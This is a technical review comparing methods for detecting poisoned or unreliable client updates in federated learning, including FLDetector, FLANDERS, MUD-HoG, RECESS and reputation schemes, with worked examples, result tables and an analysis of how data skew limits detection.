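The simplest prediction is that a client will send the same update as last time. In the scalar example, this gives the honest client an error of 0.2, because it sends 1.8 after 2.0. The sign-flipper sends −1.8 after −2.0 and also has an error of 0.2, so the server can't distinguish them without the Hessian term, however many rounds it averages.

Zhang and colleagues also tested this version. Under the untargeted attack on FEMNIST, its detection accuracy ranged from 0.34 to 0.77, depending on the aggregation rule, compared with 1.00 for the full method. Under the A Little is Enough attack, it never exceeded 0.49, while the full method's accuracy was at least 0.93.

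The term made little difference to the two scaled backdoors on CIFAR-10. In the scaling attack with plain averaging, detection accuracy was 0.86 without the term and 0.88 with it. This isn't surprising, since an update 100 times too long has a huge error under either prediction. In the scalar table, the client with scaled updates has an error of 19.8 even though its data is honest and it only multiplies its update. So these tests show that FLDetector detects the scaling, but not necessarily that it would detect a backdoor in an update of normal length.

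The simple detector mentioned earlier, which uses only the length of each update, can do even better on such attacks. Against the scaling attack on MNIST with plain averaging, its detection accuracy was 0.97, compared with 0.81 for FLDetector. But against A Little is Enough in the same setting, it flagged every honest client and none of the attackers.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) uses FLDetector as one of its case studies of how the experimental set-up can change how robust a defence appears. But researchers still build on the method. Shaaban and colleagues' defence against their own coordinated attack uses the same Hessian-based prediction, with a score over a sliding window and clustering in each round.

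### FLANDERS: forecasting all the clients together

FLDetector's formula comes from calculus and treats each client separately, apart from the shared Hessian. FLANDERS instead fits a statistical forecast to what the clients have sent. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues first described it in the preprint *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) and later in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025).

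The server puts the models from round $\tau$ side by side in a matrix $\Theta_\tau$, with one row per parameter and one column per client. It then predicts the next matrix by multiplying the last one on both sides:

$$\hat\Theta_\tau = A\,\Theta_{\tau-1}\,B$$

This is a matrix autoregressive model, which means that it forecasts a matrix from its own previous value. $A$ describes how the parameters influence one another, and $B$ does the same for the clients. For example, suppose there are one parameter and two clients, whose last models were 0.80 and 0.60. If $A = 0.95$ and $B$ gives each client a weight of 0.9 on its own model and 0.1 on the other's, the forecasts are

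$$0.95\,(0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.60) = 0.741, \qquad 0.95\,(0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.9 \times 0.60) = 0.589$$

If the first client now sends 0.75 and the second sends 0.20, their errors are 0.009 and 0.389, so the second client looks far more suspicious.

The server chooses $A$ and $B$ to minimise the total squared error over the last few rounds. The best choice of each depends on the other, so the server solves for one while holding the other fixed, then swaps them, and repeats this 100 times. $A$ has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 18.5 billion entries for a small MNIST network with 136,000 parameters. To keep the calculation manageable, the server samples 500 parameters at random and ignores the rest.

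Even then, $A$ and $B$ have 260,000 entries in total with 100 clients. Gabrielli and colleagues fit them to a window of two rounds, which provides at most 100,000 numbers to predict. The coefficients far outnumber the data, so a close fit to past rounds is no evidence that the forecast captures how honest training behaves, and that evidence has to come from the detection results.

### The anomaly score and new clients

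A client's anomaly score is the Euclidean distance between the model it sent and the server's forecast of that model. The server can only forecast models for clients that also took part in the previous round, so it scores any other client by the distance between its model and the current global model. For example, if clients 2, 3, 7 and 9 take part in the first round and clients 1, 3, 6 and 9 in the second, the server compares clients 3 and 9 with their forecasts and clients 1 and 6 with the global model. Comparison with the global model puts a new client at a disadvantage if training on its unusual data moves the model a long way.

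The first round has no history, so Gabrielli and colleagues recommend using a robust aggregation rule. From the second round on, the server keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores and discards the others for that round. A discarded client can return in the next round, whereas FLDetector permanently removes the clients it flags.

Before refitting the forecast, the server replaces each discarded model with the same client's previous one or with the global model. Without this step, if a client sent two similar bad models in a row, the second would look predictable. A client that went back to honest training would also get a high score, because the forecast would start from its last bad model.

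### Are honest clients more predictable?

FLANDERS relies on the claim that honest clients' models are more predictable than attackers'. Gabrielli and colleagues tested this on MNIST with one honest and one malicious client over 50 rounds. They measured the mutual information between each client's consecutive models, which is how much knowing one model reduces uncertainty about the next. They kept the malicious models out of the global model to isolate the clients' own behaviour.

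They repeated the test for four attacks: additive Gaussian noise, A Little is Enough, the optimised attack by Fang and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues had also used, and Min-Max, which moves malicious updates as far as possible from honest ones. The honest client was more predictable in every case, with p-values ranging from $8 \times 10^{-5}$ for A Little is Enough to $6 \times 10^{-38}$ for noise.

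These p-values probably exaggerate the strength of the evidence, because neighbouring pairs of models overlap and so aren't independent observations. The test also included only one honest client, so it can't show how much honest clients differ from one another. That variation matters because a detector works only if even the least predictable honest client is more predictable than the attackers.

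The anomaly scores give a better idea of how close the groups are. In a test with ten clients, 30% of them malicious, the average scores on MNIST were as follows:

| Attack | Honest clients | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.20 | 211.22 |
| A Little is Enough | 1.35 | 1.86 |
| Optimised attack | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Min-Max | 1.12 | 1.51 |

The noise had a standard deviation of 10, a thousand times that in the MUD-HoG tests. Over 500 parameters, such noise should have a length of about $10\sqrt{500} = 224$, which is close to the measured score. Almost any method could detect this attack. The other differences are much smaller. For the optimised attack on CIFAR-100, the average scores were 1.18 and 1.19.

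### FLANDERS against FLDetector

The main tests used 100 clients, all taking part in each of 50 rounds, with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5. The table gives the precision (the share of flagged clients that were malicious) with 20% malicious clients.

| Dataset | FLDetector, all four attacks | FLANDERS, optimised attack | FLANDERS, other three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
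| Fashion-MNIST | 0.18 to 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Gabrielli and colleagues report that when 80% of clients were malicious, FLANDERS had a precision of 1.0 on every dataset and attack, while FLDetector had a precision of 0.79 or 0.80.

In Flower's *FLANDERS*, a version of the code for the Flower simulation software, the server keeps $m-b$ clients, where $m$ is the number taking part and $b$ is the number that are malicious. The server was therefore given the exact number of attackers, although Gabrielli and colleagues present the method as not needing it. When the server flags exactly as many clients as there are attackers, each false alarm means one missed attacker, so precision equals recall (the share of attackers it catches). The published precision and recall are equal in every test.

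Precision and recall are also equal for FLDetector, so the server seems to have flagged a fixed number of clients there too instead of using the gap statistic. Flagging clients at random would give a precision of about 0.20 with 20% attackers and 0.80 with 80%, so FLDetector's apparently high precision with 80% attackers is no better than chance.

FLDetector found every attacker in Zhang and colleagues' own tests of the optimised attack. It probably failed here mainly because Gabrielli and colleagues choose new attackers at random in every round. Over a ten-round window, all clients are then malicious about equally often and end up with similar suspicion scores. FLDetector also predicts each client's update from its previous one, so a client that was malicious in the last round and is honest now gets a large error. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over past rounds works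 well when the attackers stay the same. They also blame the shared Hessian, which may fit individual clients badly when their data differ.

Two other differences put FLDetector at a disadvantage. Clients made a full pass through their data in each round, which takes more than ten steps on average, while FLDetector's formula assumes a single step. Training also ended after 50 rounds, when FLDetector would normally only be starting to look for attackers, although Zhang and colleagues found that starting earlier reduced its accuracy only slightly. The comparison shows that FLDetector can't handle attackers who change every round, but it provides little evidence about which method is better at finding attackers who stay the same.

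FLANDERS also failed badly against the optimised attack on MNIST. Its precision was 0.13 with 20 attackers, so it flagged about 17 honest clients and let through about 17 attackers, which is worse than guessing. The model's accuracy was 62% with FLANDERS and 63% with plain averaging alone.

### When most clients are malicious

The results with 80% attackers are the most unusual, because methods that rely on most clients being honest can't work there. FLANDERS ranks clients by how well it can predict their updates, so in principle it doesn't matter which group is larger. On MNIST, under the A Little Is Enough attack, it raised the accuracy of plain averaging from 11% to 84%. On CIFAR-10, with only 20 honest clients left to train the model, accuracy rose from 10% to 32%.

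The optimised attack was easier to detect when 80% of clients were malicious than when 20% were. Gabrielli and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls so many clients moves the malicious models much further from the honest ones, wrongly expecting the server to accept them anyway.

However, the server must know that there are 80 attackers in order to keep only 20 clients. If it kept the best 50, at least 30 of them would be malicious. If it kept 20 when nobody was attacking, it would discard 80 honest clients in every round. Gabrielli and colleagues mention that the server could use a fixed limit on the anomaly score instead, but the main tests don't show how well that would work.

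When the attack starts also matters, because a forecast fitted to mostly malicious models can't be expected to favour the honest ones. Gabrielli and colleagues say the attack starts in round 1 when they describe their set-up, but in round 3 for a plot of accuracy on MNIST with 80% attackers. Starting in round 3 would give the server two clean rounds to learn from, which is all the history the forecast uses.

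### Why label-flippers can pass

FLDetector's equation holds for any data, so it also holds for a label-flipper, which trains normally on false labels. In the scalar example, suppose the false labels move a client's minimum from 0 to −0.5. The client sends 3.0 and then 2.8, as the server predicts, so its prediction error is zero. It passes for the same reason as the honest client with a minimum at 0.5.

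In softmax regression, a simple image classifier with one layer, the two cases are mathematically the same. The gradient for the weights of class $c$ is the average over the client's images of

$$(p_c - y_c)\,x$$

where $x$ is the image, $p_c$ the probability the model gives to class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 if the label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. Changing labels changes $y_c$, which doesn't depend on the model. The false labels therefore add the same vector to the gradient in every round, and this vector cancels when the server compares consecutive updates. If the client uses all its images each time, its prediction error is exactly what it would have been with the correct labels. In a deep network, false labels also affect the curvature, so they may leave some trace, but nothing guarantees that it will be larger than the differences between honest clients.

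*AntiFLipper* (2025) proposes a defence against label-flipping in which clients evaluate the current global model on their own data and the server doesn't inspect updates.

Neither FLDetector's nor FLANDERS's main tests included simple label-flipping. All three backdoors in the FLDetector tests changed the update after training, by scaling it or forcing it into a certain range. In their work on FLANDERS, Gabrielli and colleagues considered only untargeted attacks and left targeted ones to future work. A different forecast wouldn't necessarily help. *STAR-FL* (2026), for instance, predicts each update from a moving average of the client's past updates and compares the two by cosine similarity, but the updates of a client that flips labels consistently can also resemble their own average.

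Prediction is better suited to attacks that break the link between a client's updates and the movement of the model, such as sign-flipping, scaling, sudden changes of behaviour and fresh random noise in every round. With noise of 0.01 in each of 40,000 parameters, as in the earlier MUD-HoG calculation, the noise alone gives the difference between two updates a length of about 2.8. For steady label-flipping, the long history in MUD-HoG is a better starting point, because it accumulates the constant shift that prediction cancels out. But it also accumulates an honest client's offset, so a server that simply combines the two methods may still reject some honest clients.

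## How can the server keep honest clients whose data are poor?

A server that expels every client with odd updates will also expel honest clients with bad cameras, careless annotators or slow processors. It can instead, for example, give these clients less weight or let them regain trust over time. How well these options work depends on what is wrong with the client, and papers use the word "unreliable" for several problems.

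### Kinds of unreliable client

In the MUD-HoG tests, Gupta and colleagues blurred the unreliable clients' images and trained these clients on only 30% of their data. The blur replaces each pixel with a nearly equally weighted average of the 7 × 7 square around it, which covers a sixteenth of an MNIST image. The smaller sample makes the clients' updates noisier. If the variance of the sampling noise is inversely proportional to the number of examples, theirs is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 times a normal client's.

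This is one reason the server can confuse them with noise attackers. Extra noise looks the same to the server whether it comes from a small sample or a random number generator, so only its size can give the attacker away. (If the client draws its 30% once and keeps it, the result is a lasting offset instead. Gupta and colleagues don't say which they did.)

Another problem is wrong labels. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) simulates this by choosing 30% of the clients and replacing 50% or 80% of their labels with a random different class. Such a client still teaches the model something. Suppose there are $K$ classes and a share $\rho$ of the labels is wrong. If $y_c$ is 1 for an image's true class and 0 for the others, the average label the client gives is

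$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y_c] = \left(1 - \frac{\rho K}{K-1}\right) y_c + \frac{\rho}{K-1}$$

The first term pulls the model towards the right answer. With ten classes, it keeps 44% of its strength when half the labels are wrong and 11% when 80% are wrong.

Systematic label errors are worse than random ones because they push the model towards one particular wrong answer. Pang, Ergetu and colleagues (2026) therefore test random label errors and systematic flipping separately in *Automating Aggregation Strategy Selection in Federated Learning*. A clinic that always records one disease as another by mistake sends the same updates as an attacker who deliberately flips those labels on the same images. No analysis of the updates can show that the clinic is honest, so the server can only decide whether to let the model learn from them.

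In *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021) call any client that isn't really training "unreliable", including attackers who make up their updates. Gupta and colleagues would also call a client with a blurry camera unreliable, but Al Mallah and colleagues would not.

Researchers often test poor data and attackers separately. *Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, for example, includes tests with poor data and tests with 20% attackers, but doesn't combine them in the same runs. Separate tests show whether a method can cope with each problem, but not whether it can distinguish honest clients with poor data from attackers.

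### Giving poor clients half weight

MUD-HoG excludes the clients it considers malicious and multiplies the weight of unreliable clients by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\nabla_\tau = \sum_{i \in \text{normal}} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\,\nabla_{\tau,i} + \alpha \sum_{i \in \text{unreliable}} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\,\nabla_{\tau,i}$$

Gupta and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$. In their hardest test, 17 of the 40 clients are normal, 4 are unreliable and 19 are malicious. If all clients have the same amount of data and the server sorts them correctly, the weights add up to

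$$\frac{17}{40} + 0.5 \times \frac{4}{40} = 0.475$$

The weights don't add up to 1 because $|D|$ still includes the excluded clients' data. The model therefore moves less than half as far as it would with a proper average. If a full step closed 10% of the remaining distance to the best model, 40 full steps would leave 1.5% of that distance, while 40 of these shorter steps would leave 14%. The step shrinks as the number of attackers grows. In the easiest test, with 34 normal clients and one unreliable one, the weights add up to 0.86.

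The server can fix this by dividing by the sum of the weights, which Gupta and colleagues' formula doesn't do. Accuracy still stayed high in the hardest test, so either 40 rounds were enough despite the shorter steps or their code rescales the weights.

The table shows what different values of $\alpha$ would do in the hardest test. The last column assumes that the weights are rescaled and that an unreliable client's noise has 3.3 times the variance of a normal client's.

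| α | Sum of weights before rescaling | Unreliable clients' share after rescaling | Noise variance of the average, with one normal client = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.425 | 0% | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 10.5% | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 19.0% | 0.069 |

Giving these clients half weight produces slightly less noise than excluding them, while giving them full weight produces more. The best weight here would be 0.3, the inverse of 3.3. But half weight improves on exclusion by so little that reducing noise is hardly a reason to keep these clients.

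A better reason to keep unreliable clients is that they may have images that other clients lack. Suppose the 21 honest clients have 1,000 images each, and one class has only 300 images in total, 240 of them with a single unreliable client. Expelling that client leaves 60 images of the class for training. Keeping it at half weight adds the influence of another 120, even though half of its pictures are blurred. The difference could easily go unnoticed in overall accuracy, because if the class is equally rare in the test data, a model that never recognises it loses at most 1.4 percentage points.

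Gupta and colleagues make this argument about rare classes but don't test it. They report results only for $\alpha = 0.5$, so we can't tell whether 0 or 1 would have been better. Their data are also poorly suited to testing the argument, because four unreliable clients hold only about a tenth of each class on average and seldom more than a fifth. A more useful experiment would give most of one class to an unreliable client and measure how well the model recognises that class at each weight.

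### Excluding clients that aren't training

Al Mallah and colleagues' method, attestedFL, compares each client with its own past. After a warm-up period, the server includes a client's model in the average only if the client passes three tests:

1. The distance between the client's model and the global model must shrink fast enough from round to round.
2. The client's consecutive models must become more alike, as measured by the cosine similarity of their output layers.
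3. The client's error on a small validation set held by the server must not keep rising.

Al Mallah and colleagues specify that a client whose performance stays flat passes the third test, because the server's validation set may not suit every client's data. A camera that is always equally blurry could therefore pass, while one whose lens gets dirtier over time might not. Gupta and colleagues describe the test as stricter than this, saying it excludes clients that don't improve accuracy.

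The experiment trained a model to recognise the mode of transport from recorded trips by ten travellers in Montréal, each acting as one client, with one or two attackers. An honest client's consecutive models had similarities between 0.95 and 1, while an attacker's were scattered between 0 and 1. Using all three tests raised accuracy by an average of 50% compared with no defence.

As described in the paper's text, the first test excludes clients whose speed is more than four standard deviations below the mean, but the published formula accepts only those clients. If the mean and standard deviation are those of the clients' own speeds, no client in a group of ten can be more than three standard deviations from the mean. With ten clients, the rule in the text would therefore exclude nobody, and the formula would exclude everybody. Al Mallah and colleagues report that this test alone raised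 accuracy by 41%, so their code presumably used a different rule.

The results also provide little evidence about honest clients with poor data. In the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, every client had a copy of the same training set, and Al Mallah and colleagues don't report how often the server excluded honest clients.

Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, look for lack of progress without inspecting updates. In their method, FL-LTD, each client reports its average training loss $\ell_{\tau,i}$, and the server calculates the relative change:

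$$\Delta_{\tau,i} = \frac{|\ell_{\tau,i} - \ell_{\tau-1,i}|}{\ell_{\tau-1,i} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if the change is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high. It reduces the weight of flagged clients without excluding them, and it does rescale the weights.

The second rule would also flag honest clients with wrong labels. Suppose there are ten classes and half of a client's labels are wrong at random. The best possible model that doesn't memorise the errors would have an average loss of 1.79 on that client's data, compared with 2.30 for guessing. Once the loss levels off near 1.79, the server may flag the client in every round.

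Bhaskar and colleagues tested FL-LTD on MNIST with five clients, one of them malicious, for 20 rounds. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 41% for plain averaging. However, they describe the attack as reporting false losses, which plain averaging doesn't use, so something else must have lowered its accuracy. An attacker could also report a smoothly falling loss while sending any update.

### Sending clients a test

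In *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) have the server test clients rather than wait for suspicious updates. The server sends each client a slightly altered copy of that client's last update, disguised as the combined update. The researchers expect an honest client to respond consistently, because its data, even if unusual, keep pushing its updates in the same direction. An attacker that calculates its updates from other clients' updates should respond more erratically.

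To make the test, the server shortens the client's update to length 1 and adds noise to the first 10% of its entries until its direction has changed by about 18°. A smaller change detects attackers better, but they can recognise the test more easily. The server then compares the test $t$ with the client's response $g$. If $s$ is their cosine similarity, the client's abnormality is

$$a = \begin{cases} -s\,\lVert g\rVert & \text{if } s < 0 \\ -s/\lVert g\rVert & \text{if } s \geq 0\end{cases}$$

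A positive value counts against the client. For example, a response of length 2 with a similarity of −0.5 has an abnormality of 1, and a response of the same length with a similarity of 0.5 has one of −0.25. (The pseudocode divides by the length in both cases, which would penalise long malicious updates less than short ones.)

Yan and colleagues compared RECESS with FLDetector. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the Min-Max attack, with 20% of clients malicious.

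| Data | FLDetector | RECESS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 51.8 | 62.9 |
| CIFAR-10, degree of non-IID 0.5 | 55.1 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-10, degree of non-IID 0.8 | 1.8 | 58.4 |
| FEMNIST | 56.2 | 78.5 |

RECESS did better in every row, although the 1.8% may be a misprint, since guessing would give about 10%. The honest clients in these tests had unusual data, not poor data. The same formula can pass noisy clients, but it doesn't distinguish them from noise attackers. Suppose the noise in a client's update is twice as long as the useful part and is independent each time. Two such updates have a similarity of about $1/(1+2^2) = 0.2$, which is positive, so the client passes, as does a noise attacker with the same proportions.

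Clients that flip labels can also respond consistently. Under a label-flipping attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 44% with RECESS and 41% with plain averaging, compared with 66% without an attack. When Yan and colleagues replaced RECESS's weighted average with the median, accuracy rose to 61%, but the median can suppress the honest outliers that RECESS is supposed to protect.

Tests without attackers give some idea of how much accuracy is lost by discarding honest updates. On FEMNIST, accuracy was 82.4% with plain averaging, 82.3% with RECESS, 82.1% with Multi-Krum, 79.0% with the median and 68.6% with Krum. Multi-Krum discards the most distant updates, yet its accuracy was only 0.3 points below that of plain averaging. This fits the earlier calculation that excluding a few clients has little effect on overall accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the model became worse at recognising rare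 characters.

### How a client regains trust

A client's data can improve, for instance when someone cleans the camera, so it matters how long a flag lasts. Some methods keep a reputation for each client and update it every round. Anley, Genovese and colleagues (2025), in *FLIFRA*, use a moving average:

$$R_{\tau+1,i} = \gamma R_{\tau,i} + (1-\gamma)\,S_{\tau,i}, \qquad S_{\tau,i} = 1 - \frac{d_{\tau,i}}{\max_j d_{\tau,j}}$$

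where $d_{\tau,i}$ is the distance between the client's update and the median update. A client whose reputation falls below a threshold gets a weight of zero, but the server continues to score its updates, so it can return. The weakness for honest clients is that the most distant client always scores zero for the round. If nobody is attacking and an unreliable client is always the furthest away, its reputation shrinks towards zero.

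With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reputation falls from 1 to below 0.3 after 12 rounds with a score of 0, and climbs from 0.3 to above 0.85 after 15 rounds with a score of 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the same changes take 24 and 31 rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) uses 0.9 and reports that, in a test with 20% attackers, honest clients' reputations stayed above 0.85 for all 100 rounds, while those of attackers who began attacking in round 10 were below 0.3 by round 30.

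In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server judges whole rounds instead of individual clients. After an unsuccessful round, it multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in it by a penalty below 1. After a successful round, it multiplies their reputations by a number slightly above 1, capping each reputation at 1. Honest clients are supposed to recover because they also take part in successful rounds. If the two factors are 0.5 and 1.1, a client needs eight successful rounds to make up for an unsuccessful one, and its reputation tends to fall if more than 12% of its rounds are unsuccessful. Since clients with low reputations are less likely to be selected, recovery gets slower as their reputations fall.

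RECESS gives each client a trust score $T_i$ that starts at 1. A failed test lowers the score by 0.1 times the abnormality. The client's weight in the average is

$$\frac{e^{T_i}}{\sum_j e^{T_j}}$$

so a client with a score of 0.3 has $e^{-0.7} \approx 0.5$ times the weight of a client with a score of 1. Just before the score reaches zero, the weight is still 0.37 times that of a client with a score of 1, and then the server excludes the client altogether.

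| Method | What a flag does | How the client regains trust |
|---|---|---|
| MUD-HoG, for unreliable clients | Halves its weight in that round | Three normal updates replace its short history |
| attestedFL | Excludes it from that round | It passes all three tests in a later round |
| FL-LTD | Reduces its weight for a fixed number of rounds | It gets no new flag during those rounds |
| FLIFRA | Sets its weight to zero while its reputation is below the threshold | Its updates stay close enough to the median |
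| *Fast, Private, and Protected* | Makes its selection less likely | It takes part in successful rounds |
| RECESS | Lowers its trust score, and excludes it permanently at zero | About ten good rounds in a row, if its score is still above zero |

Many newer methods penalise clients gradually. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) sorts clients into trusted, suspicious and untrusted, and gives suspicious clients partial weight. It is more lenient early in training and lets temporarily unreliable clients recover. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026), clients gain trust slowly but can lose it quickly. This makes it harder for an attacker to regain influence, but it also penalises honest clients with occasional faults.

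Reputation measures how badly a client behaves, not whether it is malicious. *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (2025) added noise at three levels, with maximums of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. Clients with the least noise kept fairly high reputations for a long time, while those at the two higher levels lost theirs within the first few rounds. An honest client with very noisy updates could lose its reputation just as quickly.

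### Telling rare data from wrong labels

Clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both tend to have a high loss, but the server should treat them very differently. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that favour high-loss clients to learn rare data also favour clients with wrong labels. On a set of brain scans, such methods did worse than plain averaging once some clients had wrong labels. Adding a defence against wrong labels also reduced the weight of clients with rare data.

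Their solution compares the loss with how well the model can separate the client's images into classes without looking at the labels. The model's middle layers turn each image into a vector of features. If $n_j$ of the client's images fall into cluster $j$, with average features $\mu_j$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all its images, the dispersion score for $C$ classes is

$$\text{dispersion} = \log \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{C} n_j\,\lVert \bar\mu - \mu_j\rVert^2}{C-1}$$

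Common data have a low loss and high dispersion, whereas rare data have a high loss and low dispersion because the model hasn't yet learned to separate the images. If the loss is high but the model separates the images well, the labels are probably wrong.

Each client calculates both numbers and sends them to the server, which sorts the clients into three groups in every round. The server can tell a client with wrong labels to skip the round, or to train only on images that the model classifies with high confidence, using the model's labels instead of its own. The second option lets the client use some of its images, although probably not those of classes the model has barely learned. The method relies on clients reporting their numbers honestly, so it is better suited to handling careless annotators than attackers.

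FedPCA gives more weight to clients with low dispersion, provided their labels seem reliable. Blurring probably makes images harder to separate, so a client with a poor camera could look like one with rare data. FedPCA might then increase the weight of a client whose weight MUD-HoG would halve.

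## How does detection change as clients' data become less alike?

The more clients' data differ, the easier it is for an attacker to pass as an honest client with unusual data. In the extreme case, the attacker sends exactly the gradients that such a client would send in every round. The server can't detect this attacker from its history, because an honest client would have the same history.

### What no history can reveal

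Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, derive a lower bound from this idea. They describe how much honest clients differ by a number $G^2$, which limits the average squared distance between one honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert\nabla \ell_k(w)-\nabla \ell_{\mathcal{H}}(w)\rVert^2 \leq G^2$$

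Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest clients, $\ell_k$ is the loss on client $k$'s data and $\ell_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the average loss of the honest clients. $G^2$ can be close to zero if the data are IID, and it grows as the data become more skewed.

Suppose $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious and the server's aggregation rule tolerates up to $\hat f$ attackers, with $\hat f \geq f$. Then there is a training problem on which the squared length of the honest gradient, averaged over many rounds, doesn't settle below

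$$\frac{\hat f\,G^2}{n-f-\hat f}$$

The gradient is zero at the best model, so this is an error that further training can't remove.

The proof uses a model with a single parameter. Take 16 clients, 4 of them malicious, and a rule that tolerates 4. Four clients have data that fit the value −1 best, and the other twelve have data that fit 0 best. All 16 clients, including the attackers, train honestly on the data they have. The server can't distinguish two situations:

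- The attackers are four of the twelve clients whose data fit 0. The honest clients then include all four unusual ones, and the best model for the honest clients is −4/12 ≈ −0.33.
- The attackers are the four clients whose data fit −1. The best model is then 0.

The twelve clients agree perfectly and could be the only honest ones, so a rule that tolerates four attackers has to follow them. The model therefore ends at 0, which is wrong by 0.33 in the first situation. The squared gradient there is $4G^2/(16-4-4) = 0.5\,G^2$, which exactly equals the bound.

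Chen and colleagues' theorem covers rules that use one round at a time, but the example also applies to a server that keeps every past update. Each client sends the same updates under the same name in both situations, so any server ends with the same model in both. The best compromise is a model of −0.17, which leaves a squared gradient of $0.125\,G^2$ whichever situation is real. In the earlier example with 600 clients, the server could solve the problem by counting who had sent the large updates, but here those counts are the same in both situations.

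An undetectable attacker can only pull the model towards what some honest client's data might have supported. With IID data, that gives it almost no influence. As clients' data become less alike, it can do more damage and still be undetectable.

Chen and colleagues also analyse a rule whose guaranteed error has the same form as the lower bound but is 7,560 times larger. The theory is therefore a better guide to how the error grows than to how large it will be.

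### How skew misleads each kind of detector

Most attackers don't imitate honest clients this well, so their gradient history can still help detect them. But as clients' data become less alike, honest clients look more suspicious to every kind of detector discussed so far, in different ways.

**Prediction.** FLDetector predicts every client's next update with one shared estimate of the curvature. If client $i$'s own curvature is $h_i$ and the shared estimate is $\hat h$, then after the model moves by $\Delta w$ the prediction errors are

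$$\text{honest client: } |h_i-\hat h|\,|\Delta w|, \qquad \text{sign-flipper: } (h_i+\hat h)\,|\Delta w|$$

If an honest client's curvature is 5, the prediction uses a curvature of 2, and the model changes by 0.1, the client's error is 0.3. A sign-flipper whose own curvature is 2 has an only slightly larger error of 0.4. If the sign-flipper's curvature were 0.5, its error would be 0.25, and the honest client would look worse than the attacker. Averaging over ten rounds doesn't help, because the mismatch comes from the client's data and persists as long as the data stay the same.

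Clients with different classes can easily have different curvatures. In softmax regression, the curvature for the weights of class $c$ is the average of $p_c(1-p_c)\,xx^\top$ over the client's images, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to that class. An image with $p_c = 0.5$ contributes 25 times as much as an equally bright one with $p_c = 0.99$. A client whose images are hard for the model to classify therefore has much higher curvature than one whose images the model has already learned.

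The server could estimate each client's curvature from that client's own past updates. In the example, this would remove the honest client's error, but also the sign-flipper's, because its updates fit a curvature of −2 perfectly. The server could treat negative curvature as suspicious, but honest clients training a neural network can have it too.

**Running sums.** SafeguardSGD evicts clients whose summed updates drift too far from the others'. Suppose the noise in one update has length $\sigma$ and the limit after $T$ rounds is $4\sigma\sqrt{T}$. A lasting offset of length $b$ moves an honest client's sum by $bT$, which exceeds the limit once

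$$T > \left(\frac{4\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

The server expels the client after 400 rounds if the offset is $b = 0.2\sigma$ and after 100 rounds if $b = 0.4\sigma$, so doubling the offset cuts the time to a quarter.

MUD-HoG divides the long histories into two clusters and flags the smaller one, which can consist of honest clients with a rare class. For example, two honest clients who are the only ones with a certain class could join the four normal clients and two label-flippers from the earlier example. The table gives the total squared distance, which k-means tries to minimize, for the two relevant ways of dividing these eight clients.

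| Long history of the rare-class clients | Label-flippers in the smaller cluster | Rare-class clients in the smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | 25.3 | 37.7 |
| (10, 7) | 52.0 | 37.7 |

In the first row, the server catches both attackers. In the second, the rare-class clients are further from the normal clients than the label-flippers are, so the server expels the rare-class clients and keeps the attackers. More rounds wouldn't change this, because both groups' offsets grow at the same rate.

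FoolsGold has the opposite problem, because it reduces the weight of clients that resemble each other. Suppose two honest clients' summed updates share a common part of length $g$, and each adds an offset of length $b$ at right angles to the common part and to the other offset. Their cosine similarity is $g^2/(g^2+b^2)$. If some other client resembles no other client, rescaling leaves the weights unchanged. The two clients then lose all their weight when $b$ is less than about $0.78g$ and keep full weight when $b$ is more than about $1.28g$.

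Skew helps FoolsGold only if it makes clients different from one another. If 100 clients each hold only one of ten classes, a typical client shares its class with about nine others, and their offsets point the same way. Honest clients would then look like colluders even though the data are as skewed as possible. Fung and colleagues' set-up avoids this problem because it has ten honest clients, one for each digit.

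### What FLDetector, FLANDERS and MUD-HoG tests cover

Zhang and colleagues varied the degree of non-IID from 0.1 to 0.9 on CIFAR-10, with 28 of 100 clients malicious and the coordinate-wise median as the aggregation rule. For each attack, FLDetector's detection accuracy fell once the degree of non-IID passed a certain level. The level depended on the attack, but they don't give the numbers. At their default of 0.5, FLDetector made no mistakes against the untargeted attack, the scaling attack or the distributed backdoor attack, so its accuracy against these presumably starts to fall at 0.5 or above. Against A Little is Enough, its accuracy at the default was only 0.87.

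Across the whole range, removing the flagged clients still made backdoors work much less often and left the final model at least about as accurate as without FLDetector. Yan and colleagues' comparison shows a worse result at 0.8, unless their figure of 1.8% model accuracy is a misprint.

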